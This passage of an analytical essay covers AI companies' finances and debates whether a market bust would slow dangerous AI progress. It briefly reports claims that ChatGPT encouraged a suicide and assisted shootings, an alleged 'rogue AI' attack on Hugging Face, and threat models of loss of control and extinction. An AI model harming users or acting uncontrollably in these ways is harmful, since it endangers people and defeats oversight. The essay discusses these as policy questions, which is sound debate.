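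These figures also support one of Zitron's scoops. In late 2025 he reported from leaked bills that Anthropic had spent about $2.6 billion on Amazon's cloud through September, against revenue of about $2.5 billion. The revenue matches the S-1, and the bill is within the S-1's total for computing. Zitron said he didn't know how much of the bill was for inference. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, a blog post about the leak, took the figures as a sign that Anthropic's costs weren't separating from its revenue as a healthy startup's should. They have since separated, with revenue growing 13-fold in a year and spending on computing just over fourfold.

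Outsiders disagree about the size of the margin. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%. The economist Brad DeLong, reconstructing other analysts' reasoning, relays a claim that the margin on inference alone rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. PitchBook thinks Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion requires a gross margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. By PitchBook's estimate, the margin is already in that range, but revenue would have to grow to at least four times the $80 billion annual rate that Sacra estimates for October.

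Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says Anthropic is profitable, citing its positive cash flow, and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, calls it a bank with a money-losing AI business on the side, because its savings earned $1.1 billion in interest in the first half of the year, more than its operating loss. He warns that the interest will disappear as Anthropic spends its savings, and that about 80% of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage and so benefit directly when prices fall.

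Anthropic's third-quarter results partly support Kedrosky. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the ratio of revenue to computing spending fell from 2.08 to 1.72. Anthropic blamed this mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing power that it had bought at high prices. It also estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million. But paying a premium for extra capacity implies that Anthropic was short of computing power, and Zitron's argument gives no reason to expect a shortage. He denies that the shortage reflects real demand, and in *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie* he blames it on the desperation of the large cloud companies and on two AI labs that depend on their backers' money.

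### Promises to pay

Zitron's argument about the contracts is stronger. In *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026), published in June, he counted $375 billion of commitments by Anthropic to buy computing power and chips. Anthropic's S-1 shows that his figure was far too low. An amendment of November 2 put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, and another eight days later raised them to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In *We must pay Google the difference*, Dina (2026) wrote that an earlier draft included $518 billion of computing that the company largely couldn't cancel.

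The total sounds worse than it is, because the payments run until 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the first 12 months and had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, before it raised $81.3 billion by going public. The payments after that will be harder to meet, at about $381 billion more by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. To keep spending on computing at 57 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of a little over $200 billion a year. Zitron wrote in June that it had to reach $174 billion a year by 2029, which is in the same range. Anthropic could get there, since it grew 13-fold in the past year, but it couldn't easily cut its costs if growth stopped well short of that.

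OpenAI is much more dependent on investors. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and had reached an annual rate of only about $50 billion by the end of November, so the year's revenue won't cover the computing bill, let alone salaries and marketing. The Miami Herald's *Ed Zitron predicts an OpenAI collapse* summarizes Zitron's view that OpenAI can afford this spending only because of a $122 billion funding round, of which it had received at least $50 billion by July. Zitron also cites OpenAI's plan to spend more than $852 billion by the end of 2030, with about $750 billion tied to contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

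OpenAI doesn't dispute that it needs outside funding. Fortune (2025) reported on documents in which the company projected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and meaningful profits by 2030. Obsolete puts the expected losses before then at $115 billion, nearly four times what Uber burned before it became profitable.

So Zitron's conclusion that OpenAI depends on new funding still holds, even though the premise he based it on is wrong. The contracts also weaken Obsolete's reply to him. A lab that makes money on each customer can, in principle, save itself by training fewer models, but that won't help if it has already promised to pay for the computers.

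### Circular financing and contagion

*Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes one deal in which the chipmaker AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts' worth of AMD's chips (the industry measures data centers by the electricity they use). AMD pays Anthropic for shares, and some of that money returns to AMD as payment for chips, which AMD reports as sales. If Anthropic failed, AMD would lose both its investment and a customer.

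How much of the demand is circular depends on the amounts involved. Zitron quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia as saying that data centers cost $80 billion to $100 billion a gigawatt. Huang was presumably thinking of data centers full of Nvidia's chips, but at that price 2 gigawatts would cost at least $160 billion. AMD's $5 billion would cover about 3% of that, so nearly all the money would have to come from elsewhere.

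The cloud companies have closer financial ties to the AI labs. Amazon and Google pledged up to $65 billion more to Anthropic in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic rents its computing power from both. According to Nolan, nearly half its revenue also passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users. In *AI's Circular Psychosis*, Zitron argues that these companies' AI business therefore depends on the venture capital their customers raise. That was true of Anthropic in 2025, when it spent far more on computing than it earned, and it is still true of OpenAI. In 2026, however, Anthropic's own customers paid enough to cover its computing bill.

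Suppliers can also back loans instead of providing cash. Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a data-center company, stops paying for certain equipment, which makes lenders willing to charge less. Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing. It moves part of the risk from lenders to companies with other sources of income, so a failure would hurt more firms but might be less likely to ruin any one of them.

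A failure could spread to the major cloud providers. In *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, Parekh quotes *The Information*'s finding that OpenAI and Anthropic account for over half of the $2 trillion in future business these providers have under contract. Zitron calculates that OpenAI provides at least 71% of Microsoft's AI revenue and Anthropic 80% of Amazon's. Bloomberg separately put OpenAI's share at Microsoft at 70% or more, as Zitron notes in *Don't Look Up*.

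How alarming these shares are depends on the size of each company. OpenAI contributed $24.1 billion to Microsoft's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. Microsoft took in $305 billion in 2025, so losing OpenAI would cost it less than a tenth of its sales. CoreWeave has no comparable revenue from other customers, and Oracle has less than Microsoft, so Zitron's forecast of contagion is much more plausible for them.

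It also matters whether anyone else would want the computers. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was paying extra for capacity and would probably have taken some of OpenAI's. Zitron answers that investors and banks would pull back from the whole industry at once, leaving both labs asking for money "at precisely the moment that everybody will be cutting back". This worry is reasonable, but less so for Anthropic while its operations bring in cash. Zitron also exaggerates OpenAI's share when he puts its $50 billion at more than half of the world's spending on AI computing. The Miami Herald article that reports this claim also puts spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at $300 billion. The two totals may not count the same things, but the gap is very wide.

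### Zitron's record

For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without requesting good or bad ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He threw out unfalsifiable predictions and scored those whose outcome was known.

Some of Zitron's misses are hard to excuse. Google had forecast 500 million users for Gemini by the end of the year. Zitron called that so unrealistic that "someone at Google should have been fired", by which he meant its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron saw no realistic buyer for the coding company Cursor, which then sold for $60 billion. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu objects to Zitron's confidence as much as to his errors, because a forecaster who speaks with near certainty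 should almost never be wrong.

Luu also cites errors that the journalist Timothy B. Lee found in a spreadsheet Zitron used to add up Anthropic's 2025 revenue. It left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated the two months from August 21 to October 21 as one month. Another reader noticed that it included a February 30. Zitron thought his total of $3.6 billion was suspiciously low compared with Anthropic's own statements, and the S-1 gives the figure as $4.59 billion.

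Zitron's errors don't always favor his argument. In *AI Is Slowing Down*, he multiplied 190 gigawatts of planned data centers by Huang's figure of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt and got $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. The correct answer is $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion.

Luu defends Zitron on one point. A Reddit user had said Zitron wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the forecast wasn't wrong. Luu left it out of his scoring because it was almost certain to come true. OpenAI itself expected its costs to exceed its revenue, so it would have to raise money or fail.

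Luu's assessment has weaknesses. ChatGPT chose the sample of predictions, and Luu, who plainly finds Zitron exasperating, scored them alone. He says he wrote the post after four hours' sleep and that it almost certainly contains several errors. It covers only predictions that have already come due, so it can't show whether OpenAI will eventually go bankrupt. Zitron's bad forecasts are no reason to dismiss his reporting, which is considerably better.

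Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts when nobody else had published them, and several outlets, including Reuters, repeated the numbers but credited only the *Financial Times*. His leaked figures for Anthropic's Amazon bills have held up, and he drew attention to the cloud companies' dependence on two customers. He has also softened a little on the technology. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026), he accepts that language models can usefully speed up small, manageable pieces of work, though he thinks their cost is inexcusable.

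## Whether a bust would make AI less dangerous

Marcus and Zitron both expect a bust, and both think AI is already doing harm. But neither appears to have said that a bust would make AI safer. That argument comes mostly from safety advocates, people who want AI slowed because they think it could cause a catastrophe, and they disagree about it among themselves.

### What Marcus and Zitron fear

Marcus told the news agency AFP in 2023 that AI's threats to human existence might currently be "overblown", according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. That spring, he had signed an open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. These positions are consistent, since people can want a pause without expecting extinction.

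Marcus set out his current view in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. Marcus (2026) replied in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", where p(doom) is the field's slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. He thinks people are too resilient and too widely scattered for machines to annihilate. He does take other catastrophes seriously, including AI-generated pathogens, wars that start from AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

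Marcus thinks AI systems are too unreliable, not too smart, for the power and internet access that companies are giving them. He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, what he calls "incorrigible AI" until they can make it trustworthy. He would also like a deal with China. Because he has lost faith in the American government, he proposes a public boycott as a last resort. None of this depends on AGI being close. He ruled out AGI for 2026 and 2027 in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*.

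Zitron (2026) is more critical of Coxon. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, he calls self-improving AI a "still-theoretical" idea and describes language models as "poorly-programmed cloud software". He complains that Coxon ignored the harms AI has already done, including a suicide that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged, mass shootings it allegedly assisted, and pollution in Black communities from gas turbines that power a data center. Coxon's one tangible example was an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Zitron traces the attack to OpenAI's testing of new models on ExploitGym, a collection of 869 hacking challenges. He thinks that blaming such an event on an unstoppable machine lets the people who ran the test avoid responsibility.

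Marcus agrees that the so-called rogue AI is "really just bad software". A safety advocate could accept that description and still be frightened, because software nobody can reliably control gets more dangerous as it gets more capable. The disagreement is over how capable it will become and how soon.

Marcus also accuses safety advocates of making the problem worse. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) claims that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time advocates say that AI will kill everyone, but he gives no figures. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, suggests why fear and investment might rise together. The financial advice he has had from safety advocates was mostly bullish, including a tip to buy Nvidia. People who expect AI to become powerful enough to threaten humanity generally expect it to make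 a lot of money first. This doesn't show that the warnings caused the investment, since rapid progress could have caused both.

### What they say about a bust

Marcus had "mixed feelings" about a bust when he last discussed its consequences for AI research at length, in July 2024. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024), he feared an AI winter, when money and interest dry up, as they did after the 1980s boom in rule-based "expert systems". He hoped that after a quiet period researchers would turn to techniques that work better. He quoted the investor Phil Libin, who told him that AI needs new algorithms but that impatient investors prefer to build chip factories. Marcus presented this possible revival as a route to better AI and did not claim that a bust would reduce the danger in the meantime.

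Marcus's worries about a crash itself are economic. Zuckerman's *Govern or Be Governed* reports a conference talk in which Marcus asked how large the "blast radius" would be and whether it would reach pension funds and banks. When he declared in November 2026 that the bubble had popped, he again wrote about money.

Zitron sees nothing to welcome in a crash. He writes in *Premium: Bursting Bubbles* (Zitron, 2026) that bubbles are "always, without fail, destructive" and benefit only the wealthiest. He accepts that language models are now a dangerous tool for ordinary cybercriminals, and he argues that without flattering press coverage the labs could not have raised the money to train models for hacking. But those models would still exist after a bust, and he doesn't say that a bust would reduce the danger.

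Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute who cites Zitron, goes further and treats the bubble as the main threat. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he points out that many data center loans fall due within a few years. A crash could come even if AI does transform the economy, if the transformation takes longer than lenders expected.

### From falling shares to slower progress

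A bust would reduce risk, the argument goes, because investors would put less money into AI, so computing power would grow more slowly and models would therefore improve more slowly. Researchers would then have longer to learn how to control the models, and legislators would have longer to pass laws.

A fall in share prices needn't cut investment by much. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours who has written about how a crash in AI stocks would affect safety work, notes that the big cloud companies have other revenue that holds up in a downturn. He says this argument is weaker than when he first wrote about it, because companies now borrow more to pay for AI and spend more relative to their revenue. The sell-off of November 2026 shows why borrowing matters. Marcus passed on a report that banks were dumping AI loans and that buyers of technology bonds were refusing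 to take more. He also thought Nvidia's interim chief executive would be less willing than Jensen Huang to finance the company's customers, but Huang was back ten days later.

Even if investment fell, computing power would keep growing for a while. Todd estimates that the effects of a cut might take a couple of years to appear, because past spending has already paid for much of the growth. By then, new advances might have brought investors back. A reader who had worried that lower investment and slower progress would reinforce each other told Todd that this point had changed their mind.

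The chips would also remain usable if their owners went bankrupt. This objection troubled Remmelt Ellen, who publishes as Remmelt and coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a training program for researchers. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Remmelt (2025) argued that safety advocates should get ready to exploit a crash. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that labs can cut training quickly, whereas data centers need years of use to pay for themselves, so a slowdown would hurt cloud companies most and leave the labs with cheap computing power.

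Remmelt called this a solid point and found it concerning. Cheap chips would be available for at least three years, and researchers no longer under pressure to release chatbots might use them to invent more efficient kinds of AI. Marcus hopes for something close to this and thinks the new methods would be more trustworthy, but Remmelt worries that they would be more powerful.

Nesov's comment also partly supports the original argument. If training is the easiest expense to cut, a lab short of money will probably cut it first, and training produces more capable models. But the richest companies may not have to cut it. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, observed that Google has "oceans of money", that OpenAI and Anthropic have wealthy backers, and that China's AI developers are large technology companies or have their support. A crash on Wall Street might help the Chinese developers catch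 up, particularly since the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind.

Technical work also continued through the recent sell-off. During its worst week, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if nobody slowed down, though he acknowledged that they might not.

### How much time a bust would buy

Suppose a bust leaves the models of 2031 with a third of the computing power they would otherwise have had. One LessWrong commenter gave this as roughly the most that a bust might do. Better algorithms can make up the difference. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The number of years, *t*, that it takes to make up a threefold shortfall is given by:

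6^*t* = 3, so *t* = log 3 / log 6 ≈ 0.61

That is a little over seven months. A model due in January 2031 would arrive in August.

This calculation assumes that the bust would not affect research on algorithms, which is unlikely. Labs would lay off researchers, and those who stayed would have fewer chips for experiments. Some techniques also show their full value only in very large training runs, as Davidson pointed out.

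Suppose, as an illustration, that algorithms improve fourfold a year instead of sixfold in the four years to 2031. They would end up behind by a factor of 1.5^4, or about 5. Together with the missing computing power, this makes a shortfall of about 15-fold, which would take almost two years to make up at the slower rate. Most of the delay would come from the lost research rather than the missing chips.

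The delay could also be shorter than seven months. If AI doubled the speed of research on algorithms, efficiency would rise 36-fold a year, and developers could make up a threefold shortfall in less than four months. All these estimates leave out any growth in computing power after 2031, which would shorten the delay further.

A few months might be enough to finish testing a model, but passing a law usually takes longer. Marcus testified to the US Senate in 2023 and came away optimistic. More than three years later, he complained that nothing substantial had come to a vote.

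### Whether anyone would use the time

A crash could also reduce funding for safety work. Some of the field's donors hold shares in AI companies, including Anthropic, so they would have less to give. Inside the labs, safety teams would compete for a smaller budget with teams whose work brings in customers. Safety groups therefore have good reason to plan for a crash, even if they think it would slow AI down.

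They might also lose their audience. Remmelt expects that after a crash "people will dismiss and ridicule us for talking about risks of powerful AI". Whether the public would be right depends on what caused the crash. If models had stopped improving, as Marcus's theory predicts, very powerful AI would be further off and the warnings would deserve less attention. But if a lab ran out of money while its models were still getting better, as could happen in Zitron's scenario, the danger would remain and fewer people would listen. The sell-off of late 2026 looks more like the second case, since the models kept improving while the shares fell.

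In *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (Remmelt, 2025), a series of posts on LessWrong, Remmelt still thinks that a crash offers the best chance of restricting AI. Remmelt expects that executives would be distracted and short of money, so they would find it harder to fight regulation, while journalists would turn on them and the public would be angry about the waste. Because few people would still believe in superhuman AI, Remmelt wants a coalition built around other grievances, with artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, some Christians and the families of deepfake victims.

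Other forum users doubted this. Seth Herd complained that the post didn't explain how anyone would take advantage of a crash. Knight Lee expected companies such as Microsoft to buy the failed labs, people to keep using AI, and only investors to be outraged. Remmelt replied that many other people were already angry about AI, and that a crash would magnify their frustration.

Events in the autumn of 2026 give Remmelt's theory only limited support. Voters backed moratoriums on data centers before the worst of the sell-off, and Coxon's warning reached its huge audience while AI shares were still rising. People seem willing to restrict AI when they think it is powerful. A full crash may create a further opportunity to restrict it, but nobody has been able to test that yet.

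Remmelt also misjudged the timing. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against another forum member's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. To win, Remmelt needed at least two of three things to happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year falls below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

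OpenAI and Anthropic each took in at least eight times their threshold in 2025 and have already passed it in 2026. So Remmelt has lost, even though AI shares fell sharply before the deadline.

### A bust compared with a deliberate slowdown

A bust would do the most damage to the companies that depend most on outside money, whether or not they were the most reckless, so OpenAI would suffer more than Google. The bust would also end when investors regained confidence, quite possibly because a new model had impressed them, and a safety advocate would consider that the worst time for restraint to end.

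A government that deliberately slowed AI could apply the same rules to rich and poor companies, and keep those rules in force until developers met a safety standard. Marcus proposes such a pause, which he would lift once the labs "get their house in order". Some safety advocates favor harsher measures. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that prosecutors should consider charging people who build AI systems that could go rogue and kill. Its author rejects the excuse that everyone else is building them too. Eliezer Yudkowsky supports a moratorium on building data centers, as Scherer notes with disapproval.

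Some leaders of AI companies have asked for a slowdown themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies, including his own, to slow their work, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). In its headline, EconoTimes asked whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. A strategic retreat is hard to rule out while a slowdown is voluntary, because a company can also save money by slowing down and can speed up again when it likes.

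A deliberate slowdown could still fail. Restrictions in one country would give developers elsewhere time to catch up, which is why Marcus wants a deal with China. Limits on chips alone might also be too weak. By the arithmetic above, a law that cut computing power to a third but left research on algorithms untouched would cause the same seven-month delay as a bust, although legislators could tighten the law.

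The table compares what Marcus, Zitron and safety advocates want. Safety advocates are a varied group, so their column gives common positions.

| | Marcus | Zitron | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is powerful AI near? | No. He expects no AGI in 2026 or 2027. | No. He calls self-improving AI theoretical. | Many think it could be. Mowshowitz says superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year. |
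| What is the main danger? | Unreliable systems with too much power, and misuse by people | Economic damage from the bubble, and harm AI is already doing | Loss of control over AI more capable than people, possibly ending in extinction |
| Is a bust welcome? | He has mixed feelings. He fears an AI winter but hopes for better methods afterwards. | No. He says bubbles are always destructive. | They disagree. Remmelt sees a chance to win restrictions but expects ridicule too. |
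| What should replace the present course? | Neurosymbolic AI, regulation, and a pause on systems nobody can trust | Rules and changes in society to stop another bubble inflating | A slowdown or halt that governments enforce, at least until developers can show that their systems are safe |
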